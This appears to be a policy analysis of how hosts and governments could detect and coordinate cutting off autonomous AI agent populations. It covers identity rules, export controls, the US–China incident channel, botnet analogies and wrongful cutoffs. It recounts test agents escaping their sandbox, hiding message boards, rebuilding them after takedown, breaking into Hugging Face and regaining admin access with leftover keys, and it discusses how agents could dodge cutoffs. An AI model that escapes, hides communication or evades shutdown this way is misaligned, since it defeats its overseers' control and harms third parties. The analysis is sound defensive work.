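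China's real-name rules require many online services to identify their users. Rules in force since January 2023 apply this requirement to services that generate text, images or sound. Providers must verify users with a mobile number, an identity card number, a company registration code or the national online identity system, and may not let unverified users publish through the service. A mobile number can lead to a named person because Chinese phone companies must also register their customers' identities.

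Under separate Chinese rules from August 2023, a provider that finds a customer using generative AI for something illegal must warn, restrict, suspend or cut off that customer, keep records and report to the authorities. The rules expressly cover services sold through an API, but only those offered to the public in mainland China. They probably don't cover a foreign customer who buys from a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary.

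The United States has no such sign-up rule. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule On* (2024) read the unfinished 2024 proposal for cloud identity checks as covering anyone who resells cloud computing capacity, which might have included some hosts. Sanctions are already available. When the Treasury lists a person or a cryptocurrency wallet, every American router, host and payment company has to stop dealing with it. This comes close to a simultaneous refusal, but the Treasury needs a name or a wallet to list, and an agent can create new wallets.

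The European Commission's strongest power under the AI Act is to require developers, including foreign ones, to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For an open-weight model, that could stop official downloads without removing copies that hosts already have. National courts could order a host in their own country to suspend an account.

### Whether one permissive country is enough

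An agent refused under one country's strict laws could move to a country that lets its hosts serve anybody. Those hosts would need chips, a way to take payment and protection from foreign pressure, so one permissive country does not necessarily make strict laws elsewhere pointless.

Most countries get their best AI chips from American companies. American exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and meets reporting requirements. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that if a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may also impose import restrictions or put companies on its export blacklist. Malaysia, according to the article, will make data centers disclose their GPU imports and power use, which would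 help the government find the machines but not the agents using them.

Stopping new shipments doesn't switch off chips that have already arrived, and those chips could last for years. By the earlier estimate, eight B300s could serve about 15 very active agents running Kimi K3, so a permissive country with 1,000 B300s could serve nearly 1,900. That is far fewer than the hypothetical ten thousand, but more than enough for a small population of agents.

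Cutting off payments is a quicker way to apply pressure. Card companies, Circle and routers could drop a host that ignored every warning. The host would then lose its legitimate customers and might have to raise prices for customers with no alternative. If the host rented its machines, the cloud company might lose more from American sanctions than from evicting it.

China is the main exception to dependence on American chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s as they tried to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the companies were "probably many years behind", but he was defending his government's chip policy. The forecast that China would rent so much computing abroad does suggest that its own chips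 fell short of demand. But inference is less demanding than training, and the Chinese host SiliconFlow was already serving DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips in February 2025.

But China is a poor example of a permissive country, because it has the strictest identity rules of the three and its regulators can order a host to act without going to court. The countries with looser rules mostly rely on American chips. The pessimistic argument would be much stronger if China exported many of its own chips to a country that did not oversee hosts.

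An agent may not need to look for such a country. Most of the providers on LLM Gateway's list are in the United States, which doesn't require them to identify token buyers. For now, an agent refused by one American host could probably try several others before it had any reason to go abroad. A permissive country would matter more if American hosts began refusing agents together.

Slow cooperation can have the same effect as a permissive law. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. If an American victim traced an attack to an account at a host in Hangzhou, the host might have to wait for permission even if it was willing to help.

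### The US–China incident channel

The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, which might shorten that wait. The White House statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" ("SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The Chinese version is nearly identical. Neither statement defines an incident or requires anyone to suspend an account or hand over data.

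The planned US-China AI incident channel could cover an agent running on a foreign host. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, said an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that quietly bought tokens with stolen money would not meet Chan's threshold.

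If the channel worked well, an American warning about an agent on a Chinese host could reach a regulator with the power to stop it within hours. A Chinese warning about an agent on an American host might take longer to act on, because the US government would have to persuade the host, obtain a court order or impose sanctions.

There is little sign yet of how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"), by 玉渊谭天, a Chinese commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, listed unsettled questions, including which losses of control to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that didn't report them. The next talks were due on 27 November, according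 to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue begins"). Neither government appears to have announced any use of the channel by then.

Both governments would also have to hear about an incident before they could report it. Lee and Hedlin (2026), in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include"), point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, although some states have reporting laws. Chinese regulators have broader powers, but several agencies share them. An American host that found a runaway agent among its customers could close the account without telling the federal government, and the agent could continue running at a host in China.

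## Cutting off an agent population at every host

In a coordinated cutoff, many hosts refuse to serve the same agent population at about the same time. If the hosts act days apart, agents refused by one host may simply move to another that hasn't acted yet.

### The steps of a cutoff

Someone has to detect the agent population, connect its requests to accounts, and describe it in a form other hosts can use. Someone with authority then has to decide to cut it off and notify the hosts. The hosts then have to refuse the agents and watch for their return.

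| Step | Who could do it today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A victim, a host or a router | A tested way to tell unsupervised agents from ordinary programs |
| Attribution to accounts | The host, with the router's help if the agent buys through one | A quick way to compare a victim's records with a host's |
| A shareable description | Whoever investigates first | A common format that reveals little about customers |
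| Decision | Each host for its own customers; courts for companies in their jurisdiction | A person or body whose decision all hosts accept |
| Notice | The investigator, by contacting each firm | A current list of emergency contacts |
| Refusal | Each host and router | A promise to act within a set time |
| Watching for return | Each host, on its own service | A way to pool what hosts see after the cutoff |

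The agent's description may be the hardest part to get right. Other hosts can't use one host's account numbers, and a customer's name doesn't help if the agent pays with stolen cards. A useful description might include a cryptocurrency wallet, the network address of the server where the agent's program runs, or a stolen password that keeps appearing in its prompts. Hosts that don't store prompts could look for the password only in new requests, and hosts that run models in encrypted enclaves couldn't look for it at all.

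A host can suspend its own customer in minutes if someone on duty has permission to do it. A warning from a competitor takes longer to assess, because the host has to decide whether to trust the sender before it looks at the evidence.

### How long it took in July 2026

The best evidence on timing comes from the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. The agents were supposed to solve hacking exercises in an isolated environment, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might have the solutions. According to Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate the attack, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

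The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except the date of Hugging Face's own cutoff, which comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flags the agents' activity, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the server with the message board offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
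| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, and Hugging Face cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and begins containment |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work using the research model's family |
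| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack nine days after they first broke into Hugging Face's production systems and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion a week before OpenAI made the connection, without knowing whose agents they were. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports that Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the attack when it disclosed it. A company can therefore block an agent before anyone has identified it, but the agent may keep running elsewhere.

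The two companies made the connection by comparing traces. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. While investigating, Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Hosts could compare traces like these without exchanging whole prompts.

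Containment also took more than a week. In the early hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI needed three more days to shut down the model family, but it missed one version, which it shut down six days later.

Three days after OpenAI took the agents' message board offline, they built another out of folder names and found a new way onto the internet. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key and other material that earlier agents had left behind, and used these to regain administrator access. Hosts watching for a population's return would therefore have to look for its files and stolen keys as well as its accounts. They would also have to protect their monitoring systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging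 Face breach* (2026), the secrets the agents could read included credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

Yet this was a much easier case than a population running on open weights. OpenAI controlled the research model's weights, the machines and the test, and it had detailed records of what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying those records. OpenAI could stop the test for all 1,200 agents without deciding which ones had joined the attack, and no paying customer depended on the test. Each host of an open-weight model would have only part of the record, and would have customers to protect.

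The agents also still depended on OpenAI's computers. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes breaking in and breaking out, which have both happened, from full escape, which he considers still hypothetical. The July attack is therefore good evidence of how long attribution can take, but not of how well hosts would cooperate.

Notifying other companies took longest. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its models, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Those notices covered more than the Hugging Face attack, and many probably required separate investigations. But for a cutoff to work, hosts would need to hear about an agent population within hours.

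### Closing accounts, blocking behaviour and withdrawing a model

Once hosts have received a warning, they can act against accounts, against a pattern of behaviour, or against the whole model.

| Instrument | Speed | Harm to legitimate users | How agents might continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | Minutes once the host has a list, which may take days | Low if the list is accurate | With other accounts |
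| Blocking a pattern of behaviour | Hours to write and test a rule | Depends on how many ordinary programs match | By behaving differently, or at a host without the rule |
| Withdrawing a model from sale | Minutes, without identifying any customer | Everyone who uses the model loses it | With another model |

Closing accounts is the most precise method, but a population that keeps opening new ones can outlast it. Blocking activity that matches a pattern also catches accounts opened after the investigation began, but the pattern has to be distinctive. A busy agent's usage pattern would match thousands of companies' coding agents, while a particular stolen password might match only the population and its victim.

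When a match is uncertain, a host could reduce the harm of a mistake by slowing the account before shutting it off. The very active agent in the earlier example takes 5,000 steps a day. A limit of 500 requests a day would cut its work by 90%, but wouldn't affect a wrongly flagged customer who makes 300 requests a day. It would still slow a busy program at a hospital or bank, so the host would need somebody to review the case quickly.

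Withdrawing a model in an emergency avoids the need to find the agents first, but it also cuts off the model's other customers. Suppose 1,000 very active agents all use DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter, each processing 255 million tokens a day. Together they would process about 1.8 trillion tokens a week. The model handled 41 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one October week, so about 96% of the interrupted traffic would belong to other customers.

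If every host withdrew V4.1 Flash, the disruption to the agents might be small, because an agent with fallback models set up at OpenRouter could switch within a single request. The agents might lose some ability or pay more, but they could still use Kimi, GLM or another open model. To cut the agents off, hosts would have to withdraw those models too, and the harm to legitimate customers would grow with each withdrawal.

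Withdrawal would make more sense if the population depended on unusual weights. For example, someone might retrain a model to attack computer systems and offer it through a few hosts. Those hosts could remove it without affecting users of the original model, and the agents might find no close replacement. The people who retrained it could still run their own copy, however.

### Botnet takedowns

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Like an agent population, it can use machines in many countries and rebuild itself from whatever survives. Emotet, one of the largest, infected more than 1.6 million computers, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

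In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's servers. Packet Storm's *Emotet* reports that the operation took two years to plan. Paganini (2021) reports in *Operation Reacharound* that the police took over at least 700 servers. They had to do this simultaneously so that the criminals couldn't use the remaining servers to rebuild, according to NetSec.news' *Europol Announces Takedown of the Emotet Botnet*.

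The police also used Emotet's own update system against it. Dark Reading's *Intl. Law Enforcement Operation Disrupts Emotet Botnet* explains that they replaced the malware on servers they controlled with their own file. Infected computers downloaded the file, which stopped the criminals from communicating with those computers. In April, the police used the servers to uninstall Emotet from the infected computers.

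The takedown stopped Emotet for almost ten months and left it much smaller. It returned in November, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on computers that TrickBot had already infected, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals* (2022) counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries between Emotet's return and March 2022. That is about 8% of the earlier total, although the two counts cover different periods.

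Acting simultaneously and watching for outside help would matter just as much against agents as against botnets. A person or another agent population could restart the agents with new accounts, much as TrickBot restarted Emotet. But hosts couldn't spend two years preparing while a population grew, so they would have to agree on the procedure in advance.

Hosts also can't delete an agent's program from somebody else's server, as the police did when they used Emotet's update system to remove it from infected computers. But hosts can refuse to run the model, which immediately affects every agent that has no other source of inference, because an agent can't choose its next step without a model. An infected computer, by contrast, stays infected when it loses contact with the criminals.

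### Shared databases of prohibited content

Technology companies already help each other recognise images of child sexual abuse. When one company finds such an image, it calculates a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and adds the hash to a shared database. Other companies check uploads against the database without exchanging the image itself. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar database for terrorist images and videos in 2016.

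The March 2019 murders at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the killer broadcast live, tested such a system. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, and the other 300,000 appeared on the site before it removed them. People had edited the video, so Facebook shared hashes of more than 800 versions with other companies.

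Hosts could share hashes of wallet addresses, stolen keys or payment card details in much the same way. A host would learn that one of its customers matched a warning but wouldn't see another host's customer list. It could then review the account and decide for itself what to do.

Hashes would work badly for an agent's prompts because the agent's history changes at every step, while a copied video stays nearly the same. The agent's opening instructions may stay the same, so they are better suited to hashing, but a popular agent program sends identical instructions for thousands of legitimate users. Hash databases also work because companies agree on which images are prohibited. Two hosts could disagree about whether anyone responsible was in charge of the agent that sent a given request.

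### What companies and governments have arranged

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has the most developed arrangement. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about serious AI risks. The group's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participating companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell open-weight models through their clouds, but the list includes no independent hosts or routers.

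The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers much of what a warning about agents would contain. The *Progress Update* mentions threat actors, technical signs of attacks and models' ability to act autonomously. Members may use the information to improve detection and plan for incidents, but the published summary doesn't mention a duty to refuse service to anyone. The group plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, so small hosts may have to wait.

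Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information through the Frontier Model Forum about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. The three companies have a commercial reason to stop this extraction. A company that hosts open-weight models has less to gain from helping a rival host cut off a paying customer.

OpenRouter's reporting API, described earlier, is closer to what a cutoff would need, but it works only for OpenRouter's customers. Hosts of open-weight models appear to have no published agreement to act on each other's warnings or to respond within a set time.

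US government arrangements mostly address related problems. In 2025, the White House ordered an information-sharing centre for AI security, but officials were still discussing it with industry in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), has published a voluntary playbook for sharing information about AI threats. A newer clearinghouse called Gold Eagle handles software flaws that AI systems discover, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It could help a company repair the flaw an agent used to break in, but it isn't meant to stop the agent.

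Emergency powers are also weak. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully and quickly cut electricity to an AI system that had escaped control. If companies didn't act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go to court. Backup power could also keep a data center running, as it did in two recent cases when the grid connection failed. Cutting power would be an even worse way to stop agents on shared hosts, because thousands of other customers use the same machines. The paper also criticises current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

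Exercises could expose some of these gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran two tabletop exercises in 2025 about a loss of control at an AI lab. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. Hosts could run a more practical exercise by letting a harmless test agent buy tokens from each of them. An organiser would send out a warning and measure how long the agent kept running.

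### Competition law and liability

Competing companies that agree to refuse service to a customer may be breaking competition law, even if they have a good reason. In 1941, the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of clothing designers and textile makers whose members refused to sell to shops that also stocked copies of their designs. The guild argued that the copying was wrong, but the Court held that this didn't entitle its members to organise a boycott.

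A court would probably be more sympathetic to hosts that were stopping a dangerous agent, particularly since they don't compete with it. The legal risk would be greater if a large host used a false warning to harm a startup or pushed small hosts to adopt checks they couldn't afford. Hosts can reduce the risk by sharing evidence and letting each company decide for itself. But then one host that fails to act may again be enough to keep the population running. A court order would avoid most of the competition problem but would cause some delay.

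In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits companies' liability when they exchange information about cyber threats with the government or each other, and it exempts those exchanges from competition law. It doesn't permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. It also might not cover warnings about an agent that has attacked nobody and is paying for more copies of itself, because that may not count as a cyber threat.

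The Act will also expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. It has lapsed twice since autumn 2025, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Thirty-five business associations want Congress to renew it through 2035 in the annual defense bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Department of Homeland Security has already replaced a separate forum for discussing threats to critical infrastructure, and it left out the liability protections that companies had valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

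A host's contract usually protects it when it closes an account by mistake, though large customers may have negotiated stronger terms. The host could face a more serious claim, for defamation or lost business, if it wrongly told ten competitors that a customer was running a rogue agent. The agent's next victim might sue a host that ignored a credible warning, but courts have had little chance to decide such cases.

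### Wrongful cutoffs

Past cutoffs have hurt people who did nothing wrong. In June 2014, Microsoft got a court order that gave it control of more than 20 web domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service some criminals were using. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but a technical error also cut off legitimate users, millions of them according to No-IP. Microsoft returned the domains within days.

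A mistake about one person can last longer. In 2021, Google closed a San Francisco father's account after its software flagged photographs he had taken of his son for a doctor. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google didn't restore the account. If Google had shared its decision with other companies and they had followed it, he could have lost their services too.

As with the metadata check described earlier, hosts could easily cut off more legitimate customers than agents. If ten hosts have ten million accounts between them and 1,000 belong to the population, hosts using a shared description that wrongly matches 0.1% of the others would cut off about 10,000 legitimate customers. Someone could also send a false warning to damage a competitor, so hosts need a way to check who sent each warning.

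A temporary hold would limit the damage. Hosts could suspend matching accounts for 24 hours and then restore each one unless a person had confirmed the match. If each review took an hour, the hosts would need well over 1,000 reviewers working normal shifts to check 11,000 accounts in a day. They would need a more precise description, much quicker reviews or a longer hold. Customers who run essential services could register an emergency contact for the host to call before suspending their accounts.

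### A hypothetical cutoff

Suppose a population has 1,000 agents. Ten large hosts serve 900 of them, which make 90% of the requests, and smaller hosts serve the other 100. Someone has identified the accounts and sent the ten hosts a convincing warning, and all ten refuse the agents within six hours. These numbers are invented, and six hours is far shorter than any interval in the July attack except the one for OpenAI's first emergency measures.

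The number of agents that keep running depends on how many of the 900 have a working account at a smaller host or can open one. The table is based on the assumption that the surviving population then doubles every week.

| Refused agents that move | Agents still running | Time to return to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 23 days |
| One in five | 280 | 13 days |
| Half | 550 | 6 days |

The cutoff works well in the first case but sets the population back by less than a week in the last. Growth could be slower than the table assumes, because the refused agents lose any credit left in their accounts and the survivors may have to pay higher prices. Freezing the population's stablecoins at the same time could slow growth further.

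The smaller hosts may not have enough capacity for every agent that moves to them. If one in five of the refused agents moves, the population's traffic at those hosts rises from about 25 billion tokens a day to 71 billion. If the smaller hosts could serve at most 300 of these agents, the population would stop growing at 300, as long as the ten large hosts kept recognising its agents when they tried to return. The ten large hosts would have cut the population by 70%.

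A second cutoff by the same ten hosts would achieve little, because the surviving agents are now running elsewhere. The sudden increase in traffic at their new hosts could help investigators find them, even if those hosts can't read prompts. If half of the 280 survivors had gathered at one small host, that host could cut the population to 140 by refusing them too, provided somebody contacted it before those agents opened accounts at several others.
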